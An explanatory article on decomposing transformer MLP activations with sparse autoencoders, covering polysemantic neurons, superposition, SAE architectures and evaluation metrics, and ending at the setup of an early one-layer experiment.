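# Decomposing the Distributed Neurons of a Transformer Layer with Sparse Autoencoders

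## Neurons, the residual stream and why a neuron can look opaque

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few learned directions, and researchers use it hoping that people can say what each direction stands for. They do this because the model's neurons, the many thousands of simple units it computes with, are hard to interpret directly. The obvious approach is to collect the texts that make each neuron fire, but for most neurons those texts have no clear common theme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things, while a monosemantic neuron responds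 to only one.

Almost all the neurons in a layer can look opaque. *Darkness Visible* (2026) assigns roles to 27 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and leaves about 3,040 others opaque. A layer can still be readable in such cases, because its activity is a long list of numbers, and a list can have a simple structure even when each entry is hard to interpret on its own. How that happens depends on what the layer does with the numbers.

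### One layer, step by step

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and it is small enough to follow. It has 12 layers and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token, which is a word or piece of a word (*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, 2026). The model looks up a learned vector for the token and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. The sum is the start of the residual stream, the running vector passed from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map (multiplication by a matrix), computes something, and adds the result back.

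Each layer has two parts. Attention comes first and moves information between tokens, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. Then comes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

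Here $x$ is the token's residual-stream vector after a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The matrix $W_{in}$ projects it from 768 numbers to 3,072, the usual factor of four. Each of the 3,072 rows of $W_{in}$ is a pattern, and its dot product with $x$ scores how well the token matches that pattern. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each score separately. In GPT-2 it is the GELU, which pushes negative scores to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. $W_{out}$ projects the results back to 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream.

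A neuron is one of the 3,072 entries that come out of $\sigma$. It has a pattern that it reads, an activation, which is a single number for how active it is, and a fixed vector that it writes in proportion to that number. The MLP's output is the sum of what all the neurons write, plus a constant. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the common terms "key" for the pattern and "value" for the written vector. Some newer models have a gated MLP, with two projections up instead of one. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) explains, for a family of protein models, that the activation is then the product of a score that has gone through $\sigma$ and a second score that has not. A neuron is still one entry of the vector just before the projection down.

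### Two things called neurons

Some papers also use "neuron" for one of the 768 entries of the residual stream. This is confusing because the two kinds of unit differ in a way that determines whether it makes sense to examine them individually.

The difference comes from the nonlinearity. Suppose two MLP scores are 1 and −1, and $\sigma$ is simplified to a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the function depends on which axes it is applied along. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for axes of this kind.

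Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole stream, build the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it and the rotation itself into every matrix that writes to it, and change the values of all 768 coordinates without changing what the model computes. Layer normalisation makes this only approximately true. To a first approximation, then, a residual-stream coordinate has no meaning of its own, and we learn nothing about the model by failing to find one.

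The approximation that the residual stream's axes are arbitrary is wrong in one respect. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few residual-stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, large values should be spread over all of them. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found the same pattern in a model with 200 million parameters, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer held extreme values. The paper also measured kurtosis, the heaviness of a distribution's tails, which should be 3, the value for a bell curve, if features lie in random directions. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the real stream but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same data, so the heavy tails depended on the original axes.

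Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. The outliers remained under a version of layer normalisation that treats all axes alike. Rotating a finished model hardly changed its loss, which was evidence against rounding errors as the cause. Models trained with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers did as well as the ordinary one, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each weight's update by that weight's own history and so works along particular axes. Elhage and colleagues named Adam as the cause only provisionally, since they had not trained a model without it.

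A LessWrong post titled *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a model with 12 million parameters that showed no privileged basis in its residual stream after training with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) got a kurtosis of about 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD. A variant of Adam that rotates the gradients first also gave about 3, with practically no loss of performance. When they put standard layer normalisation back into the model with rotated gradients, kurtosis rose to 188. Layer normalisation can therefore produce outliers even when the optimiser no longer favours the axes, although Adam can also produce them without it. *S2D* (2026) slightly oversimplifies when it presents this body of work as showing that the outliers are a preventable product of the optimiser.

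The outliers appear in the same coordinates whatever the text. A coordinate that is huge on every input is unlikely to represent a concept, so the outliers don't make the coordinates interpretable.

MLP neurons have privileged axes, so individual neurons could be readable, and some are. Gurnee and colleagues took five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point and searched, over 100 million tokens, for neurons that fire on the same text in different copies. As a control, they looked for matches among random mixtures of a layer's neurons. Between 1% and 5% of neurons beat the control by the required margin (1,253 of 98,304 in GPT-2 Medium). Most of these have a clear interpretation. One, for example, fires when the previous token contains a comma. This is not a count of readable neurons, since the cut-off was arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, and a neuron that is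 readable in one copy may have no match in the others. The result does suggest that the axes matter in training, but that most neurons do not recur from one copy to another. Evidence in the wider literature, much of it on vision models, is also mixed. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) cites findings on both sides and describes a growing consensus that networks have at least some tendency to represent single ideas with single neurons.

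### Features and codes

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. By hypothesis, the model represents it as a direction in activation space, and the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Elhage and colleagues considered two ways to define which properties count. Allowing any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", while allowing only properties people can understand would exclude anything a model discovers before people do. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

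A network can represent features with its neurons in several ways. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) borrows an example from the neuroscience literature, in which a network must represent four colours and four shapes. A local code might have 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code has eight, four for colours and four for shapes, so a green square switches on two of them. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons can form 16 patterns, one for each coloured shape. Inspecting neurons one at a time works well for the first two codes but reveals almost nothing about the dense code, although it represents the same 16 objects. A later neuron that can only add up its inputs also has trouble with the dense code, since there is usually no weighted sum that picks out, say, everything green.

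People call both the compositional and the dense arrangement "distributed", which Olah thinks has confused the discussion. For interpreting neurons, the useful sense is the narrower one, in which a feature is distributed if many neurons represent it jointly and no single neuron does so alone.

### Rotation

The mildest way a feature can be hidden is for its direction to be tilted away from the axes of the individual units. For example, two units might represent two features, French text and computer code. French text lies along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and code along (−0.6, 0.8), which are at right angles and have length 1. French text at strength 5 gives the activations (4, 3), and code at strength 5 gives (−3, 4). A French comment inside a program, with both features at strength 5, gives the sum, (1, 7).

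Each unit looks polysemantic when read separately. The second is at 3 for French, 4 for code and 7 for both, so its strongest examples are a mix. The first goes up for French and down for code, and the two effects nearly cancel when both are present. Yet no information is lost. When both are present, the dot product of the activations (1, 7) with the French direction is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5, and with the code direction it is −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 7 = 5. There are two features in two dimensions, and both can be recovered exactly once their directions are known.

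This problem arises most naturally in residual-stream coordinates. MLP neurons are more constrained, as the −3 shows, because a ReLU neuron's output cannot be negative, and two directions with no negative entries can be at right angles only if they share no neurons. A tilt therefore needs neurons that normally stay above zero, so that a feature can lower their activation. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves a related result for networks that learn to classify. Training with enough units recovers the underlying variables only up to a linear mixture, which leaves every unit looking mixed. If training also keeps activations non-negative and penalizes large activations, and there are exactly as many units as variables, then under the paper's model of the data each unit represents a single, separate variable. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since there is no reason to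 expect a language model's MLP to have exactly as many neurons as there are features worth representing.

### Superposition

The layer probably has far fewer dimensions than features. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite orthogonal. A space of *n* dimensions has exactly *n* directions at right angles, but many more if small overlaps are acceptable, roughly on the order of exp(*n*) according to Elhage and colleagues.

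That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since the exponent depends on how much overlap one accepts. A standard argument with random directions guarantees about exp(*n*ε²/4) directions in *n* dimensions with every pairwise overlap (the cosine of the angle) below ε. For 768 dimensions, a tolerance of 0.2 guarantees about 2,000 directions and a tolerance of 0.3 about 30 million. Careful placement does better than random placement, but Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that once the directions far outnumber the dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least about 1/√*n*, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions.

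When features overlap, they interfere: one active feature makes others appear faintly active too. This interference is tolerable because most features are rarely active. If *k* other features are active in a space of *n* dimensions, their small overlaps add up roughly like random noise, to about √(*k*/*n*) of a full-strength signal. Twenty active features in 768 dimensions give noise of about 0.16, which a threshold can remove. If 768 features were active at once, the noise would be about as large as the signal.

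Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were always on, the model kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Suppose the five feature directions are unit vectors forming a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions then have a dot product of 0.31, and the others −0.81. When only feature 1 is on, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and applying the ReLU leaves only feature 1. When features 1 and 3 are both on, they partly cancel, so each reads 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is off, reads 0.62. Only feature 2 survives the threshold, so the output is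 wrong about all three features. If each feature is on a tenth of the time, independently of the others, a given pair coincides on one input in a hundred, which is rare enough for the error to be tolerable. If each is on half the time, a given pair coincides on one input in four, which is too often.

Single axes look hopeless under this arrangement. The horizontal axis of the pentagon rises for three features and falls for two.

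It is unclear how much of this carries over from toy models to language models. Liu and colleagues examined four open families of models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that all are strongly superposed. But they measured the output matrix, treating each vocabulary token as a feature, so their evidence is directly about word vectors and only indirectly about MLP neurons. In the toy models of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a narrow network represents some features and leaves others out even when all of them are equally common and important, so superposition does not ensure that every feature gets a direction. Zhou and Klindt prove that when a classifier has fewer units than the number of independent directions its labels depend on, the best encoding is generally not linear, in which case "one feature, one direction" is an approximation.

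Where the linear picture holds, the features are still recoverable in principle because only a few are active at a time. The sparse autoencoder is trained to find them.

### Merging without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic even in a model without superposition. Bricken and colleagues, who had believed roughly that removing superposition would make neurons readable, tried to build such a model by forcing activations to be sparse during training. In some runs only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

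A single neuron is enough to illustrate their explanation. Suppose the neuron can only be on or off, and exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, is present at any time. Each feature is followed by a different token. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

If the neuron fires only for A, the model's prediction is certain when it fires, and the loss is zero. The other three quarters of the time, the model must divide its probability evenly among three tokens, and the loss is ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always chooses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss because a neuron that is on half the time carries more information than one that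 is on a quarter of the time. Under squared error, with the next token as a target of one 1 and three 0s, the two arrangements tie at 0.5. The preference for polysemantic neurons therefore depends on the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, not only on the shortage of neurons.

This kind of opacity is worse than a tilted or crowded set of directions because, when the neuron fires, its activation is the same for A as for B, and no later analysis of that activation can tell them apart. The toy neuron is an extreme case, since real neurons take graded values and a layer has thousands of them. Still, it shows that some neurons may be mixed because discarding a distinction benefited the model.

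### What would count as a good decomposition

Several structures can produce the same unreadable neurons, so a proposed set of replacement parts needs a test beyond whether it looks tidy. Bricken and colleagues set three criteria.

First, each part needs a description of when it is active, and that description has to hold up on varied text, including examples written to break it. A part described as "Korean text" should be active on Korean and inactive on Japanese. Second, changing the part's value should affect the rest of the model in a way that fits the description, so increasing the Korean part should make Korean tokens more likely. Third, the parts together must explain a significant portion of what the layer does. One can measure this by how well the model still predicts text when the parts replace the original activity.

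A decomposition can easily meet some of these criteria and fail the rest. The raw neurons reproduce the layer perfectly, but most of them have no usable description. A few well-chosen directions may have excellent descriptions and predictable effects but account for almost nothing that the layer does.

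## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns one activation vector from the language model into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from that list as a weighted sum of directions. One entry of the list, together with its direction, is a latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record the activations at one place in the network, and adjust the SAE until it rebuilds them well from few latents. This training doesn't change the language model and needs no labeled text.

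### Encoder, decoder and loss

For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and a dictionary of $M$ latents, Bricken and colleagues use

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder subtracts the constant vector $b_{dec}$ and the decoder adds it back, so the latents only have to represent how a token's activation differs from a typical one. The dot product of each of the $M$ rows of $W_{enc}$ with the centred activation $x - b_{dec}$ gives one latent's score. The entries of $b_{enc}$ shift these scores, and a negative entry acts as a threshold. Applying the ReLU then gives $f_i(x)$, the activation of latent $i$. The decoder multiplies each $f_i(x)$ by a direction $d_i$, a vector with $n$ entries, and adds the results to $b_{dec}$ to get the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. $M$ is usually several times $n$,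 because under superposition the layer would represent more features than it has dimensions.

Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many activations. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to a large commercial model, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations, each multiplied by the length of its feature's direction. The researcher picks $\lambda$, which sets how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for sparsity.

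Suppose an SAE with three latents receives the vector (1, 7) from the earlier example of a French comment inside a program. The latents have the French direction (0.8, 0.6), the code direction (−0.6, 0.8) and a third direction (0, −1). The encoder patterns equal these directions, and all biases are zero. The scores are 5, 5 and −7, and the ReLU turns them into 5, 5 and 0. The decoder adds 5 × (0.8, 0.6) to 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) and gets (1, 7) back, so the error is zero. The penalty is 10$\lambda$. A real SAE follows the same steps on vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, and its error is never zero.

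The length factor stops training from lowering the penalty just by rescaling. Without it, training could halve every activation and double the length of every direction. The reconstruction and the set of active latents would stay the same, but the penalty would halve. Repeating this would drive the penalty towards zero without making anything sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every direction at length 1. Multiplying by the length also prevents it, without a constraint, because halving $f_i$ and doubling $\lVert d_i\rVert$ leaves their product unchanged.

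The L1 penalty is a substitute for penalising the number of active latents directly. Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, which the L1 penalty has and the count lacks because it changes in jumps.

After training, a latent's encoder pattern usually differs from its decoder direction. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder pattern for the first feature is also (1, 0), it picks up 0.8 of the second. The pattern (1, −1.33) picks up all of the first and none of the second, although it points well away from (1, 0). Bricken and colleagues saw encoder patterns tilt away from decoder directions in this way when latents had similar directions. Neel Nanda, who repeated their work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder pattern and its decoder direction. A latent's "direction" refers to its decoder direction.

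### Three features in two dimensions

The French and code features were at right angles, so recovering them took no sparsity at all. The smallest crowded case has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (0,\ 1), \qquad d_2 = (0.87,\ -0.5), \qquad d_3 = (-0.87,\ -0.5)$$

Each has length 1, and any two have a dot product of −0.5. Let the encoder patterns equal the directions, with no biases.

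If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, then $x = d_1$. The scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero, so the SAE recovers the feature exactly.

If features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1, then $x = d_1 + d_2 = (0.87, 0.5)$. Feature 1 gets a score of 1 from $d_1$ and −0.5 from $d_2$, for a total of 0.5, and feature 2 also totals 0.5. Feature 3 scores −1, so its latent stays off. The SAE activates the right two latents but at half the correct strength, so the reconstructed vector is half as long as it should be.

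If all three are on at equal strength, the directions cancel and $x$ is (0, 0), so every score is zero, just as when none are on.

When two features are on, the simple encoder fails, but a better one could still recover their strengths from the activation. When all three are on, no encoder can recover the strengths from the activation alone, because adding the same amount to all three leaves $x$ unchanged. The activation determines only the differences between them. If at least one feature is off, those differences are enough to determine all three strengths, and sparsity lets us assume this. As with the pentagon, sparsity also makes it rare for features to be on together. If each feature is on a tenth of the time, about 90% of the inputs with any feature on have exactly one on, and the simple encoder is right about all of those.

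*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three directions with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two features that are on. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right rebuild every vector in the plane exactly, which contradicts the paper's claim that, given at least as many latents as features, these weights minimise the reconstruction error however often the features coincide. We would learn nothing about the three features from those four latents, but reconstruction error alone can't rule them out. The penalty can, because representing feature 2 on its own takes a total activation of 1.37 with the four latents and 1 with a latent of its own.

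### Why the encoder takes only one step

A slower method would search for the smallest set of latents that rebuilds the vector. This is the problem of compressed sensing, which recovers a long sparse list from a short list of measurements. With 4,096 latents and ten of them active, there are more than 10²⁹ possible sets, and no known shortcut works in general. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that an algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time would also solve a huge class of other problems that seem intractable. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (2014) calls this result well known for a given dictionary and proves that the harder task of learning the dictionary as well is also NP-hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and greedy methods that add one latent at a time often find the right set when the dictionary is well-behaved.

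Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods but chose the one-step encoder, partly because they needed a method that would scale to 8 billion activation vectors. They also worried that the classical methods might be "too strong", meaning that they could find properties of the activations that the model itself doesn't use. Between one layer and the next, a language model multiplies by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinearity, much as the SAE's encoder does. It doesn't run a long search, so it probably can't use a property that takes one to extract.

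That argument is good for a one-layer model, where only a matrix follows the MLP. It is weaker for a deep model, where several later layers together might do what a single step can't. A weak encoder can also miss structure that the model uses. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this shortfall the "amortisation gap". The encoder is "amortised" because it learns one quick rule for all vectors instead of running a new search for each.

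### Dead latents

A latent whose score is negative on every input outputs zero everywhere. It then has no effect on the loss and gets no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed silent over 10 million tokens. By that count about 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million working latents. (A latent for something that turns up once in 100 million tokens would probably count as dead too, so the definition is a little harsh.)

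To revive dead latents, Bricken and colleagues resampled them at four points in training. Each time, they listed the latents that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps, ran the SAE on about 819,000 inputs, and drew one input for each dead latent, favouring those that the SAE rebuilt worst. They scaled the chosen input to length 1 and used it as the latent's new direction. They gave the encoder pattern the same direction at a fifth of the usual length, so that the revived latent would fire only weakly at first and not disrupt the other latents, but the loss still jumped after each round.

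In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reduced the share of dead latents further with two other measures. They initialized each encoder pattern as a copy of its decoder direction, and they added a loss term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Up to 90% of latents died without any remedy, compared with 7% when both measures were used in an SAE of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

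Bricken and colleagues also found a cluster of latents that were not quite dead, firing on roughly one token in 10 million. They could interpret almost none of these latents and attributed the cluster to the training process.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that point in the right direction. Suppose a single feature has strength 1 and the SAE has a latent pointing exactly along it. The loss for an activation $f$ is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$ the activation is 0.5, even though a perfect reconstruction was available, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out. The penalty lowers the activation for every feature stronger than $\lambda/2$ by the same amount, $\lambda/2$, and sets it to zero for weaker features.

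Gao and colleagues devised a direct test in which they kept the latents a trained SAE had activated and searched for the activation values that best reconstructed the vector. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, these values were higher on average than the SAE's own. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test and had to raise the activations by nearly a quarter, which closed 91% of the SAE's reconstruction gap.

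Evidence from language models suggests that the penalty does more harm by leading training to worse directions than by causing shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their co-workers froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and relearned only how it scales and shifts its activations. This cured the shrinkage but improved the reconstruction only a little, because rescaling cannot repair the directions.

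The halved readings in the 120-degree example come from overlap between directions, not from the penalty, so they remain when the penalty is removed.

### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK

The encoder determines which latents are active and estimates how strongly each one is active. Only the first task needs pressure towards sparsity. Three SAE variants separate the two tasks in different ways.

A gated SAE computes two scores for each latent. If the gate score is positive, the latent is on and the magnitude score sets its activation. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. A hard on-off gate passes back no gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a loss term that trains the positive gate scores to reconstruct the activation on their own. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it doesn't change the decoder's directions. At many of the sites they tested, in models of up to 7 billion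 parameters, the gated SAE needed half as many active latents for the same fidelity.

In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has a threshold $\theta$. Scores below it become zero, and scores above it pass through unchanged. In the pentagon of five features, an ordinary ReLU can zero the scores of the active feature's neighbours only by subtracting 0.31 from every score, which also lowers the active feature's score from 1 to 0.69. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 sets the neighbours' scores to zero and keeps the active feature's score at 1.

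Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, also replaced the L1 penalty with a direct count of active latents. On a single token, a small change in the threshold $\theta$ has no effect unless a score lies right at $\theta$, so the loss has no useful slope. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, because a slight increase in $\theta$ switches off the latents whose scores lie just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from the scores in a narrow window around $\theta$. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs at the same sparsity, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs.

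TopK controls sparsity the most directly of the three. The researcher chooses $k$, and the encoder keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty and therefore no $\lambda$ to tune. In the frozen-latents test, Gao and colleagues found no systematic shift in TopK activations. The drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, whether it is a comma or part of a dense line of algebra. A later version, BatchTopK, sets only the average number of latents per token across a batch.

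In all three, a latent's activation is normally positive, so a property with two opposite poles takes up two latents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) questions whether two are necessary. Other designs change the dictionary's structure. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, train nested dictionaries of several sizes.

### Where to attach it

An SAE can rebuild any vector inside the model, and the choice of vector decides what its latents can tell us about neurons.

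A sparse autoencoder can be trained on the activations of the MLP's hidden units, which are the layer's neurons. In GPT-2 Small, these activations form a vector of 3,072 values, and each latent's direction has 3,072 weights, one per neuron. This is the most direct way to study how a feature is spread over neurons. Multiplying the direction by $W_{out}$ also gives what the latent adds to the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on these activations.

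When the SAE is attached to the MLP's output, its input is the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. $W_{out}$ has already combined the neurons' activations, and any pattern of neuron activity that it maps to zero is lost. Explaining what the layer does doesn't require those patterns, because they don't affect the rest of the model. But one can't trace a latent here back to a unique set of neurons.

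The MLP just before a point in the residual stream may contribute nothing to a latent there, because the stream also carries the output of earlier layers. Templeton and colleagues chose the stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so an SAE on it takes less compute. For GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 24,576 latents has about 38 million weights on the residual stream and 151 million on the MLP's hidden units. Templeton and colleagues also hoped to avoid "cross-layer superposition", in which a feature is spread over the MLPs of several layers and no single layer contains all of it.

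A transcoder, which is closely related to an SAE, predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it describes the layer's computation more than its activations.

At each of these sites, the objective depends only on lengths and distances, not on the individual axes, so rotating all the activations would only rotate the best dictionary. If some latents of an SAE on the hidden units lie along single neurons, that is a finding about the model, not an assumption of the method.

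### Measuring the reconstruction

L0 and variance explained describe how well an SAE works. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations, so it is 0 if the SAE always outputs the average activation and 1 if reconstruction is perfect. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, L0 was below 300 and variance explained was at least 65%.

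Variance explained treats all errors of the same size alike, though some matter far more to the model's predictions than others. Loss recovered addresses this. One runs the model three times: untouched, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and with the activation set to zero. If $CE$ is the model's average prediction loss,

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{SAE} - CE_{original}}{CE_{zero} - CE_{original}}$$

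With losses of 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5, for example, the score is 80%.

The score depends heavily on how much damage zeroing does. Setting the residual stream to zero breaks the model, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison, and percentages from an MLP and from the residual stream can't be compared. The GPT-4 SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, yet with the SAE in place GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The baseline is easy to beat even for an MLP. Bricken and colleagues mention unpublished trials in which a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similarly high percentages.

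Neither these numbers nor the loss measures interpretability. The loss rewards sparsity and accurate reconstruction, whether or not a person can make sense of the latents. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with an unlimited dictionary, which could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, but it would have no structure.

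In a more realistic case, "green" and "square" lie at right angles and are both on at strength 1. Two separate latents add 2 to the L1 penalty, while a single "green square" latent pointing halfway between them adds 1.41 and counts only once in L0. If green squares are common enough, the merged latent gives a lower loss even when the model stores colour and shape separately. Bricken and colleagues considered this as an explanation for the many latents they found for the word "the" in different kinds of text, though they suspected that some of those distinctions exist in the model itself.

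Researchers looked for a single number to measure how good a dictionary was but found none that satisfied them. In practice, people use the loss as a proxy and then inspect the latents.

### When theory guarantees the true directions

The objective does not require the autoencoder to find the model's own features, so we need to know when it finds them anyway. Suppose that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Zhou and Klindt use a classical condition for when the strengths are unique. If at most $k$ features are active at a time, no set of $2k$ or fewer directions may be linearly dependent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If two different codes with at most $k$ active features gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out.

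In the 120-degree example, the three directions add up to zero but no two of them are dependent, so the condition holds for one active feature and fails for two. When two features are active, $d_1 + d_2$ equals $-d_3$, so a code that allows negative strengths can represent the same vector in two ways. In 768 dimensions, any 769 directions are dependent, so the guarantee can cover at most 384 active features. It also assumes no noise and an unlimited search.

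Learning the directions requires more assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features are identifiable without knowing their number in advance, under conditions that include a cap on how many appear in any one data point and at least as many data points as features. Cui and colleagues study the SAE's objective and show that, as features become extremely sparse, the true directions become its unique best solution. Their result requires exactly as many latents as features, and no two directions can have a positive dot product. At most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can meet the second requirement, or 1,536 for a vector of 768 numbers, which is far fewer than in the dictionaries people train.

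Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore ask for something weaker, that two SAEs trained independently should end up with nearly the same directions and the same activations, apart from order and sign. Agreement of this kind is necessary for finding the truth but does not establish it, because two runs could share a mistake. They prove that it follows if

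- the reconstruction error is low;
- the directions active on any two inputs are, taken together, close to orthogonal;
- features occur in varied enough combinations (if two always appear together, no data can separate them).

They also prove that agreement on the directions is not enough, since one dictionary can allow several equally good codes for the same activation.

Their experiments used artificial data with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions and compared the latents that two runs activated on the same input. With a TopK SAE, the two runs shared only 11% of all the latents that either used. TopK was at a disadvantage because the artificial features could be negative and its latents can't. When the latents could take either sign, the overlap rose to 49%. A greedy search using the same learned directions reached 91%, so most of the remaining disagreement came from the one-step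 encoder. An encoder with five steps raised the overlap to nearly 100%.

The pattern changed on real activations from the small language model Pythia-160M. Two TopK runs overlapped by 40%, and allowing both signs raised the overlap to 63%. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error, but its runs overlapped by only 38%. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low overlap to difficulties in optimisation. Another possible reason is that real activations are not quite sparse sums of fixed directions. In that case, the theorems do not apply, and there is no single solution for a better encoder to converge on.

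## The first test: 512 neurons of a one-layer model

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check a sparse autoencoder against, so the evidence for the method comes from training one and testing its latents in as many ways as possible. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 on a very small language model. They decomposed the activations of its MLP neurons rather than its residual stream, so their results bear directly on whether a layer can be split into interpretable parts even when its individual neurons aren't interpretable.

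### The model and its dictionaries

The model has one attention layer followed by one MLP, which has 512 ReLU neurons and writes to a residual stream of 128 numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, books and code, and then trained a second copy from a different random starting point. They trained each SAE on 8 billion vectors of the 512 neuron activations, recorded just after the ReLU. The SAEs ranged in size from 512 latents, the same as the number of neurons, to 131,072.

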